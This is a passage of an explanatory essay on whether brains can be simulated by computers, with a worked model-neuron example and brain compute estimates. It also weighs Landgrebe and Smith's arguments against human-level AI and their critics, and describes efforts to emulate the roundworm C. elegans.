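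Cabessa and Strozecki report that networks with real-number weights keep their extra computing power if chance enters only through separate events, like coin tosses. Noise that shifts continuous values removes that power, and brains have plenty of this kind of noise. Heat jostles the ions in and around a neuron, and the channels that let them through its membrane open and close partly at random. A defender of super-Turing brains would need to find a quantity in the brain that is free of such noise.

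*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) concludes that analog and digital machines can compute the same things. Co-author Corey Maley thinks the brain is literally an analog computer. The paper's idealised analog machine consists of adders, multipliers and integrators (which add up a quantity over time). Over any limited range of inputs, it can calculate a function to any chosen accuracy if and only if a Turing machine can. Continuous machines lose their apparent extra power once they have to tolerate arbitrarily small disturbances.

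These analog machines are as powerful as Turing machines, while Maass and Orponen's noisy machines are weaker because their memory is limited. According to Ulmann and colleagues, the amount of memory a Turing machine uses corresponds to the precision with which an analog machine must hold its quantities. If noise limits that precision, it also limits the memory, and a Turing machine with limited memory is a finite automaton.

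### Simulating one neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a simplified model of a nerve cell that sums its inputs, loses charge over time, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 15 millivolts (mV) above the resting voltage, and a steady input would eventually bring the voltage to 20 mV if the neuron never fired. The time constant, which sets how quickly the voltage responds, is 20 milliseconds (ms). If V is the voltage above rest and t is the time in milliseconds, the rule is

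dV/dt = (20 − V) / 20

The voltage rises quickly at first and more slowly as it approaches 20 mV. If it starts from rest, the exact solution is V = 20(1 − e^(−t/20)). V reaches 15 mV when e^(−t/20) falls to 1/4, so the first spike comes at t = 20 ln 4, or about 27.7 ms.

A digital computer can approximate this in short steps, as it did with the cooling coffee. With steps of 1 ms, the voltage rises by 20/20 = 1 mV in the first step and by 19/20 = 0.95 mV in the second. The table compares the exact voltage with the results for two sizes of step:

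| Time (ms) | Exact voltage (mV) | With 1 ms steps | With 0.1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 7.87 | 8.03 | 7.88 |
| 20 | 12.64 | 12.83 | 12.66 |
| 27 | 14.82 | 14.99 | 14.83 |
| 28 | 15.07 | 15.24 | 15.09 |

With 1 ms steps, the voltage is still just below the threshold at 27 ms, so the neuron fires at 28 ms, about 0.27 ms late. With 0.1 ms steps, it fires at 27.7 ms, an error of less than 0.03 ms.

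Real neurons do not keep time so exactly. In 1995 the neuroscientists Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into neurons from a rat's cortex. When the current fluctuated as natural input does, the neurons could repeat the timing of their spikes to within a millisecond. When the current was steady, the timing became much less consistent with each successive spike. The simulation's errors also add up under a steady input. After a hundred spikes, the version with 1 ms steps is about 27 ms late, nearly a whole interval between spikes, while the version with 0.1 ms steps is less than 3 ms early. We can make the error as small as we like by shortening the steps.

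Noise also limits how many digits the simulation needs. Suppose a signal ranges over 100 mV and the noise is about 1 mV. A single reading can then distinguish about 100 levels, so it carries about 6.6 bits of information (log₂ 100), and seven binary digits are enough to record it. Von Neumann's two or three decimal digits are equivalent to about 6.6 to 10 bits. The standard 32-bit floating-point format has 24 bits of precision, so its rounding errors are tiny compared with the noise.

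Noise may be useful to a living thing. Ulmann and colleagues give the example of bacteria that swim in a straight line, turn in a random direction and swim on. The bacteria swim for longer between turns when conditions are improving, so the random turns help them explore and the longer runs take them towards food. A simulation that left out the randomness would get this behaviour wrong. But a program can add random numbers at each step, drawing them from a physical source of noise if a formula for generating them isn't good enough.

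The example starts from a known equation. A real neuron has branches, many kinds of ion channel and synapses that change with use, so the right equations are much harder to find. But once we have equations of this kind, their continuous quantities do not prevent a digital computer from solving them as accurately as the neuron's noise makes worthwhile.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. If brains are chaotic, the rounding errors in a simulation will grow until the simulated neurons fire at quite different times from the real ones. If an error doubles every 10 ms, an error of one part in a billion will be as large as the signal itself after 30 doublings, or 0.3 seconds. Nine more decimal digits of precision would delay this by only another 0.3 seconds.

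The same would happen to the brain itself. If we could return a brain to the exact state it was in a minute ago and show it the same scene again, heat would jostle its molecules differently. If small differences grow this fast, many of its spikes would soon come at different times. A reasonable target for a simulation is therefore to do what the brain might have done, with the same probabilities, rather than to repeat its exact history, which the brain itself could not do. Weather forecasts become useless after a couple of weeks because small differences grow there too, but a model of the atmosphere can still predict roughly how many hot days there are in an average July.

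In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag give a reason to expect these probabilities to be more stable than any single run. They studied networks with Gaussian noise, which is usually small but occasionally moves a state a long way. If two copies of such a network start in different states and receive the same input, the difference between their probabilities shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step. If it shrinks by 1% per step, less than a 20,000th of it is left after 1,000 steps, so the network cannot reliably detect whether a long string began with a 0.

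People can remember things that happened decades ago, so if the theorem applies to brains, the fraction must be extremely small. A copy of a particular person would still need to start with that person's memories, but not with every molecule in the right place.

A harder problem is that typical behaviour can depend on a small detail. If we lower the input to the model neuron from 20 mV to 15.1 mV, it fires after about 100 ms, but at 14.9 mV it never fires. A simulation with a slightly wrong input could therefore have a silent neuron where the brain has an active one. A brain that relied on such fine differences would be unreliable, since body temperature, blood sugar and tiredness all affect neurons. People remain intelligent throughout the day, so evolution must have produced brains that tolerate similar variations. But a scientist's measurements may be wrong by much more than the natural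 variation, and then the simulation's typical behaviour could be wrong too, however many digits the calculation uses.

### How much computing power a brain would need

A simulation that is possible in principle could still need more computing power than anyone can build. The usual measure of computing power is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers.

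We can use the model neuron to estimate roughly how much computation it takes to simulate a brain. Each step takes about three operations: subtracting the voltage from 20, multiplying the result by a constant, and adding the product to the voltage. For 86 billion neurons and steps of 0.1 ms, that comes to about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If each of 100 trillion synapses passes on one spike a second and each spike takes one addition, the synapses add only another 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

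Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, investigated the question much more carefully for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to estimates of the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its abilities. He found a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He also made estimates by scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex, whose work artificial systems can already approximate, but trusted these less.

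Carlsmith also used the brain's energy consumption to estimate an upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. The brain uses about 20 watts, which at body temperature could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith did not consider this kind of argument conclusive, but he thought it unlikely that matching the brain would take more computing power than such limits allow.

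He judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warned that neuroscientists disagree, and that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures. He reported that a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10¹⁷. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does nearly 10¹⁵ with 16-bit numbers.

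Copying a brain could take far more than matching its abilities. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made in 2008 for emulating a human brain at different levels of detail:

| What the emulation includes | FLOP/s | Equivalent number of Fugakus |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ | 2.5 |
| The detailed electrical behaviour of each cell | 10²² | 25,000 |
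| The small molecules in each cell's chemistry | 10²⁵ | 25 million |

If Brette is right that no part of a living cell can safely be left out, an emulation might be possible in principle but far beyond any existing computer.

A computer as fast as a brain is not automatically as intelligent, because it also needs enough memory and an intelligent program. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, would have needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store the strengths of all its synapses. He didn't have that much, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Training a program can also take far more computation than running it. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

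Analog hardware might reduce the time and energy the computation takes. Ulmann and colleagues explain that its parts all work at the same time and don't have to fetch instructions from memory, which makes some calculations very fast and saves energy. But its components vary and drift, so engineers often can't copy a trained network from one analog chip to another without retraining it. If control does pass to analog systems, as Dyson expected, their advantage is likely to be speed and energy efficiency, not an ability to compute things that digital machines cannot.

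For a fruit fly, computing power is hardly an obstacle. Its brain has roughly 140,000 neurons, so the simple model with 0.1 ms steps needs about 4 billion operations a second, which an ordinary laptop could already manage in 2014. Researchers then lacked a complete map of the fly's connections and good enough rules for how its neurons respond.

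## Landgrebe and Smith: can the brain be modelled well enough to compute it?

Even with unlimited computing power, nobody can simulate a brain without knowing which equations to run. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody will ever have the right equations for the human brain, and that human-level AI is therefore impossible. Landgrebe is a doctor and biochemist who runs an AI company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. In a review of the book, the AI researcher Walid Saba (2022) called their case perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI.

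Landgrebe and Smith published a second edition in 2025 and answered their critics in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They describe themselves there as strict materialists and, unlike Penrose, do not look for a physical process that no computer could simulate. They accept that a computer could calculate the brain's behaviour if somebody knew its equations, parameters and starting conditions, but they think nobody can obtain these.

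### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith call a system a "logic system" if explicit equations can capture its behaviour, and they contrast such systems with complex ones. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in a review of the book, lists the seven properties that they ascribe to complex systems:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolution | The system gains and loses parts, and the kinds of part can change |
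| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part interact in different ways, and their roles can change |
| Force overlay | All the fundamental forces of physics act in it together |
| Non-ergodicity | Averaging over the states it could be in does not predict the course it will take |
| Drivenness | A steady supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium |
| Context-dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting |
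| Chaos | Small differences at the start can become large ones |

The brain plausibly has most of these, though Simon points out that researchers disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is. The weather has them too, and *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) says that a computer can at best emulate a mind partially, as a forecast emulates the weather. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) had already applied this reasoning to conversation. It argued that no mathematical model of human dialogue is possible, so no program can implement one, and that a machine that cannot hold such a dialogue cannot have general intelligence.

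In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, objected that Landgrebe and Smith had shown only that nobody can yet model complex systems. They claim a mathematical impossibility and compare it to the halting problem, but offer no comparable proof. They rely instead on the limits of known methods and on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that success would require a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus. That may be so, but people who lived before the calculus could not have foreseen its invention either.

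### A gamble that makes the average player rich and nearly everyone poor

The more formal part of the argument depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. Rolling a fair die is ergodic, because the average is about 3.5 whether one person rolls it thousands of times or thousands of people each roll it once. The process would be non-ergodic if half the people had a die with a 1 on every face, the other half had a die with a 6 on every face, and nobody could swap. The average across people would still be 3.5, but each person's own average would always be 1 or 6.

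Landgrebe and Smith take a less obvious example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group grows by 5% a round. But over many rounds, a typical player wins about half the time. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is equivalent to √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. The typical player therefore loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the results are:

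| Rounds | Average over all possible outcomes | Player who wins exactly half the rounds | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £163 | £59 | 38% |
| 100 | £13,150 | £0.52 | 14% |
| 1,000 | £1.5 × 10²³ | £1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.01% |

A few extraordinarily lucky players account for nearly all of the average.

The example shows that an average over many people can be badly misleading about any one of them. But this non-ergodic process can still be modelled, because two factors and a probability describe it completely. A program could estimate all three from a few hundred rounds and advise people not to play. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems lack the recurrent patterns that make the gamble easy to describe. If they are right, the obstacle is the lack of patterns rather than non-ergodicity, and they need separate evidence for that lack.

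### From the gamble to machine learning

Engineers train a machine-learning system by adjusting it until it makes few errors on a set of examples. With enough examples, statistical theory can guarantee that it will also make few errors on new ones, provided that these come from the same probability distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as likely as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the cases a system is used on will always differ from those it was trained on. If so, good results in training and testing do not guarantee good results later.

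This step confuses non-ergodicity with a change in the rules. In Peters's gamble, wealth is non-ergodic even though the coin and the factors never change. A system without a guarantee may also still work, and how well it handles unfamiliar cases depends on what it has learned from familiar ones. Suppose a program is trained only on balls that fall for less than two seconds. If it memorises their distances, it will be useless for longer falls. But if it learns that the distance in metres is about 4.9 times the square of the time in seconds, it will correctly predict that a ball falls about 44 metres in three seconds, ignoring air resistance.

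Defenders of neural networks sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorems of 1989, which prove that a network with enough units in a single layer between input and output can match any continuous function over a limited range as closely as we like. Landgrebe and Smith answer that training may never find such a network, even if one exists. They are right, so the theorems alone cannot show that human-level AI is achievable.

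They also object that the theorems cover only limited ranges of input and functions that stay the same, while the world is open-ended and keeps changing. These restrictions matter less, because a brain's inputs are limited too. Eyes respond only to certain wavelengths, and nerve fibres can fire only so fast. A fixed function can also produce changing responses if its input includes the past. For example, someone who always follows the rule "laugh at jokes that are funny and new" will laugh at a funny joke only the first time they hear it.

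### What the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle shows

A more general reply to Landgrebe and Smith, based on physics, is that a universal quantum computer can simulate a brain if the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is true. *Your Book Review*, a 2023 review of their book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions the principle as a reason to doubt the book's conclusion.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that physics has only very incomplete models of nature, most of which suit artificial or idealised settings. They are right that it is a conjecture, but gaps in our models are not evidence that nature contains processes no computer could simulate.

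Their main answer is that a simulation needs data. To simulate a brain in full quantum detail, someone would have to know its initial state and its Hamiltonian, the expression for its energy that determines how it changes. That would mean describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with them. The principle implies that an accurate program exists, just as a correct one-line program about London's prehistoric rain exists, but it does not help anyone obtain this description or imply that anyone can find the program.

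They are right on this point, and defenders of the principle can agree. The principle counts against people who think that brains do something no computer could do even in theory, but Landgrebe and Smith accept that simulation may be possible in theory. Their conclusion is therefore weaker than "mathematically impossible" suggests. They have to show that scientists could never find a good enough model, and whether they can depends on what "good enough" means.

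The number of particles does not settle that, because we can predict when a glass of water will freeze without measuring each of its roughly 8 × 10²⁴ molecules. The standard equations for a neuron's voltage likewise replace huge numbers of ions with a few measurable quantities. If Brette is right about living cells, modellers can leave out much less than they hope, but only experiments can show how much they can leave out.

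Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one of that brain's possible histories, and would not predict an open environment. But a real brain also has only one history and cannot predict most of what happens to it. A simulated brain connected to cameras and limbs could respond to events as they happened.

### Brains also learn from a changing past

If every system that learns from the past fails in a changing world, brains should fail too. An animal can draw only on what it has inherited through evolution, what it has learned and what it senses now, and none of this guarantees that the future will resemble the past. If animals cope without that guarantee, its absence cannot show that machines will fail.

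Landgrebe and Smith hold that human brains can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. This describes what brains do but not how they do it. They explain the ability by saying that a brain is itself a complex system, while a computer is a logic system. So their argument rests on the claim that logic systems cannot do what complex systems do, and the statistics of learning do not establish that claim.

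Simon doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires. Nobody can predict a hurricane's exact path, and the best tools for dealing with one are imperfect computer models. If rough models are enough for coping, machines can use them, and if they aren't, people can't cope either. Landgrebe and Smith reply that people plainly do cope with changing situations, such as when looking after young children in a playground. This is hard for a robot, but the person doing it has no complete model of the playground either.

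Simon also mentions space missions as evidence that scientists can find accurate approximations when they try. This is a poor example, because Landgrebe and Smith accept that the movements of the solar system are easy to approximate. Weather forecasting is a better example, because it is very useful for the next few days even though it fails over long periods. A machine that must decide what to do next may not need to predict more than a few days ahead.

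### Copying a brain or building something intelligent

In Rapaport's reading, the book assumes that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. He compares this to arguing that people can reach the moon only by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. AI researchers usually want a machine that solves the same problems as a brain, without requiring it to work the same way.

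Landgrebe and Smith deny that they required a perfect emulation. They say that nobody can model, at any level of exactness, how even a foraging parrot solves a problem it has never met. This may be true, but it prevents engineers from building such an ability only if they must model it first, and they can train a neural network without a theory of how it will solve problems. Landgrebe himself has compared the design of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to alchemy, because its makers tried different arrangements until one worked.

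Simon distinguishes modelling a particular hurricane from modelling hurricanes in general. It may be impossible to predict to the minute when a real storm will reach land, but a computer can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes typically do. Similarly, a program might be intelligent in the way people are without matching any particular person. The argument is therefore stronger against uploading someone's mind than against building an intelligent machine.

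Simon considers the fallback argument that a machine must at least be complex to be intelligent. He replies that digital systems can have the seven properties too. During training, for example, a network's connections keep changing, and the network can get stuck in one region of possible solutions and never reach the others, which is non-ergodic behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a logic system can imitate some of a complex system's output without becoming one. Even so, a machine's effects on the world depend on its output.

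Landgrebe and Smith apply their argument to all organisms, not only to people. If they are right, scientists should be unable to fully model even a roundworm's few hundred neurons or a fruit fly's brain. Success would count directly against their argument, though repeated failure could have several explanations.

### Benchmarks and better tests

The 2026 paper also challenges the evidence from benchmarks, standard sets of problems on which companies report their models' scores. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming tasks on which the best systems scored close to 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models could also reproduce some of the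 official solutions from memory, so those solutions were probably in their training data.

On SWE-bench Pro, a newer collection designed to reduce the chance that models have already seen the solutions, leading models at first scored only about 23%. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

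These flaws are good reasons to distrust particular scores, but not all of them make models look better than they are. A score is too high if the model has memorized the answers and too low if the test rejects correct ones. Landgrebe and Smith agree that a bad benchmark does not show that an ability is missing.

They do, however, predict that machines will be unable to cope with symbol sequences absent from their training. An unsolved mathematical problem tests this well, because nobody can have put its solution in the training data and a proof checker can confirm every step. AI systems have now solved several famous ones. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and is therefore a logic system. This would explain the success, but they would have to give up the claim that machines cannot go beyond their training material.

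City traffic has no such fixed script, and pedestrians, drivers and roadworks keep changing it. The book demands that driverless cars have the reliability of a mathematical proof. Rapaport answered that human drivers don't have it either, and that the cars should be judged by whether they cause fewer serious accidents in total. Driverless taxis have since become ordinary in several cities. They still make mistakes, but they drive without a complete model of the city.

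The book's claim about conversation has fared worse. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that could respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. By 2023 Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did this, though he denied that it understood anything. Far more conversations are possible than anyone could record, but a learner doesn't always need to see every case. A child learns to add numbers with up to ten digits from a few hundred examples, although there are 10²⁰ pairs of them.

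Landgrebe and Smith's argument about reliability is stronger. They blame AI-written code for higher maintenance costs and for failures such as Amazon's outages of March 2026. But they also call language models very effective for programming when people review the output carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the high scores reflect little more than memorised answers.

### Uses that nobody can list in advance

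The computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman reached a similar conclusion in 2022 with a different argument, which starts from affordances. This is the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions that surroundings make possible for a particular animal. *Computational models of affordance for robotics* (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a rodent can hide behind and an insect can land on.

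Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argued that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce the next use from those already known. A screwdriver can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door, but neither use follows from its ability to turn screws. In their view, an algorithm is limited to the possibilities that its programmer has defined, while an organism can make use of new ones. Kauffman and Roli say the same of evolution. *Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology* quotes them as writing that using a thing for some purpose "precedes any syntactic symbols" that we may later put into a mathematical model.

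A program does not need a list of uses, however, any more than a chess program needs a list of positions. A program that needs a hammer can look for anything hard, heavy and easy to grip, and so find that a rock will do without being told. *Building an Affordances Map With Interactive Perception* treats the unpredictability of open environments as a reason to let robots explore and learn what they can do with objects. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* goes further, holding that insights into new uses must be computable from memories of experience, though this is an assumption behind a proposed design, not an experimental result.

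Roli and his co-authors could reply that "hard" and "heavy" are also on a list, and that a new use may depend on a property nobody thought to include. For example, someone might put a phone in a mug to make its music louder, a use that has nothing to do with hardness or weight. But a system that learns from raw images, sounds and pressures does not start with a list of properties. Its sensors limit what it can discover, as our senses limit us.

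### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

A mathematical proof would be more decisive, and van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation. They then imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect examples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. The engineer only has to produce a program of limited size that picks a humanlike response slightly more often than random guessing would, and the method does not have to succeed every time.

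The theorem is that even this task is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the length of the situation's description. The proof proceeds as follows:

1. Take a source that produces strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1. We know that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which.
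2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, under standard assumptions.
3. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method. Give it the strings as if they were situations, and the labels as if they were human behaviour.
4. Run the method several times and test the resulting programs on new strings. If one of them clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If none does, there almost certainly isn't one.
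5. This would solve an intractable problem quickly, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a flaw that affects the third step. A method for learning human behaviour does not have to work on arbitrary labels. Suppose the labels come from a cipher with a secret key. A short program that contains the key predicts them all, but they look random to everyone else. A method could learn very well how people talk without being able to break ciphers. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, which computer scientists have long accepted.

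Guerzhoy points out that, by the same reasoning, computers could not learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, yet they learned to do this years ago. Nor could they learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Van Rooij and her colleagues argue that the real task must be harder than the one they set Dr Ingenia, because they gave her perfect data. But they also made her task harder by requiring a method that works on any pattern at all.

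To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that it contains patterns of the hard kind. It may contain some, since people can encrypt messages with pencil and paper, but Guerzhoy replies that failing to predict a message encrypted with a secret key is not an interesting failure. The repaired proof would also have to account for learning methods suited to their subject, as some networks are suited to images. He claims to have shown only that this proof does not rule out human-level AI, not that human-level AI is possible.

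In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds that a physical process on Earth has already produced beings who use language. If producing them were intractable for every physical process, we would have to accept that they arose by an astronomically unlikely accident, or give up the common belief that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. This counts against the wider claim by van Rooij and colleagues that creating human-level minds is intractable, but it does not refute the theorem itself, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour. Evolution also had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, so its success does not show that engineers can do the same with far fewer resources.

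Even a repaired proof would apply only to imitating people, because in the theorem a response counts as correct only if a person might give it. A machine that consistently found better chess moves or plans than any person could fail that test because it was more capable.

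## The roundworm: a complete wiring diagram and no complete simulation

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and in 1986 it became the first animal with a connectome of its whole nervous system. That nervous system should be the easiest to simulate, yet forty years later there is no emulation of the worm that neuroscientists accept. A sceptic can fairly ask how anyone will simulate a human brain, which has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

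The problem was still unsolved in late 2026. That May, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggested that scientists might re-create a small animal's brain function within several years. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that an ordinary home computer is fast enough, so computing power is not the obstacle.

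The worm is about a millimetre long and lives for about two weeks. It crawls, searches for food, follows gradients of salt and temperature, and has sleep-like states. It also learns, for example to prefer smells that have accompanied food. An emulation would have to do all of this through the same internal processes as the worm.

### A map drawn from five worms

The biologist John White and his colleagues made the 1986 map by cutting worms into very thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope, and following each neuron from slice to slice. Their computer's 64 kilobytes of memory were too little for the task, so they traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. The project took 15 years. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let electric current pass from one cell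 to another.

The map combined parts of five worms, including a larva and a male. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. Worms with quite different connections all crawl and feed, so a simulation of a typical worm may not need every synapse to be right. But the differences make it risky to combine one worm's wiring with another's electrical recordings.

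### OpenWorm

In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that reacted to a poke on the head. The team had the connectome but not the neurons' electrical properties, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right reaction. Later projects often filled gaps in the data in a similar way, according to *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, a 2025 essay in Asterisk by a researcher who works on simulating the worm.

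The best-known project, OpenWorm, began on 1 January 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili announced on Twitter his New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, saw the message, and by early 2011 the two had put together a team. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour arises from its physiology, using a model made of separate modules that researchers could improve one at a time. David Dalrymple, who was working on a parallel project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020, but he abandoned his project in 2012.

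OpenWorm built one program that generates networks of model neurons from the connectome and another that simulates a soft body moving through fluid. *Modeling Phase Roadmap* (OpenWorm, 2026) describes the combined simulation. Its 302 neurons are all identical, and their electrical properties come from studies of muscle. They control 95 muscles, which bend a body made of about 100,000 particles. The body sends no signals back to the neurons, so they cannot respond to what the simulated worm touches.

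A standard run simulates 15 milliseconds of the worm's life, while a real worm takes a second or more to complete one wave of crawling. OpenWorm reports that the speed and shape of the movement are within 15% of a real worm's, but the same roadmap lists the software for checking this as broken. The project plans eventually to simulate all 959 cells of the adult body, and its target for adding a sense of touch was December 2026. Other researchers use its tools. For example, *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) builds on them to simulate worm neurons on a brain-inspired chip.

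### What a wiring diagram leaves out

An electron microscope can only show dead tissue. The resulting map shows where neurons connect, but not what passes between them.

The wiring diagram leaves out, among other things, whether each synapse excites or inhibits the next cell. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each have a synapse onto the other. Their wiring diagram is the same whether the synapses excite or inhibit, but their behavior can differ. If both synapses excite, activity in one neuron can keep both active. If both inhibit, the more active neuron silences the other, and the pair works like a switch. If A excites B and B inhibits A, their activity can rise and fall in turn.

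Researchers can often guess a synapse's sign (whether it excites or inhibits) from the chemicals a neuron releases and the receptors on the next cell, but the guess may be wrong. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron that has the machinery to inhibit one of its neighbours but excites it with another chemical. The strength of a synapse is also uncertain, because its size in the photographs is only a rough guide to strength.

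The electrical properties of each cell are even harder to determine. Most of the worm's neurons probably signal through gradual changes in voltage rather than spikes. *Generation of biophysical neuron model parameters from recorded electrophysiological responses* estimates that a detailed model of one neuron has up to 15 or 20 electric currents and hundreds of parameters, which comes to tens of thousands of numbers for the whole worm. Different sets of numbers can produce similar activity, so recording a neuron's activity may not reveal which set is right. For the most accurate measurements, researchers must cut open an immobilised worm and attach electrodes to its neurons, and they can measure only about three at a time.

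Neurons also release neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift through the body to cells the neuron has no synapse with. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them, and researchers have found 461 pairings of a neuropeptide with a receptor that detects it. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no simulation of the worm accounted for neuropeptides.

A connectome does not show how the worm learns. Experience changes the strength of synapses and how easily neurons respond, and a simulation that keeps both fixed cannot learn to prefer a smell.

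### How signals spread through a living worm

Randi and colleagues, at Princeton University, found out how much these gaps matter by measuring the signals directly. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active, because calcium enters them. They held each of 113 worms still under a microscope for up to 40 minutes, switched on one neuron every 30 seconds, and watched the others.

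They recorded 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and tested 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of those possible. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to count as connected to the first. About 11% of these connections were inhibitory.

The team then built a simulation from the connectome to predict the responses, inferring the signs of the connections from gene activity and making standard assumptions about timing. Real responses tended to be stronger when the simulation predicted strong ones, but it predicted their size less accurately than using the average response for every pair would have. When the team adjusted the strengths and signs to fit the measurements, while allowing only the connections in the wiring diagram, the agreement improved but was still poor.

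Neuropeptides explain part of the failure. When the team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides, anatomy predicted the responses somewhat better. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet in normal worms it strongly affected three types of neuron that should not have responded according to the wiring diagram. In the mutants, these responses were weaker or absent. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through this kind of signaling.

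The study's engineered worms crawl at about a seventh of the normal speed, so their neurons may not behave quite normally either. Responses also varied between trials, and some of the disagreement could come from the simulation's assumptions about timing. But the measured responses, which include effects the wiring diagram leaves out, predicted which neurons are active together in an unstimulated worm better than any of the anatomical models did.

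### Worms with bodies

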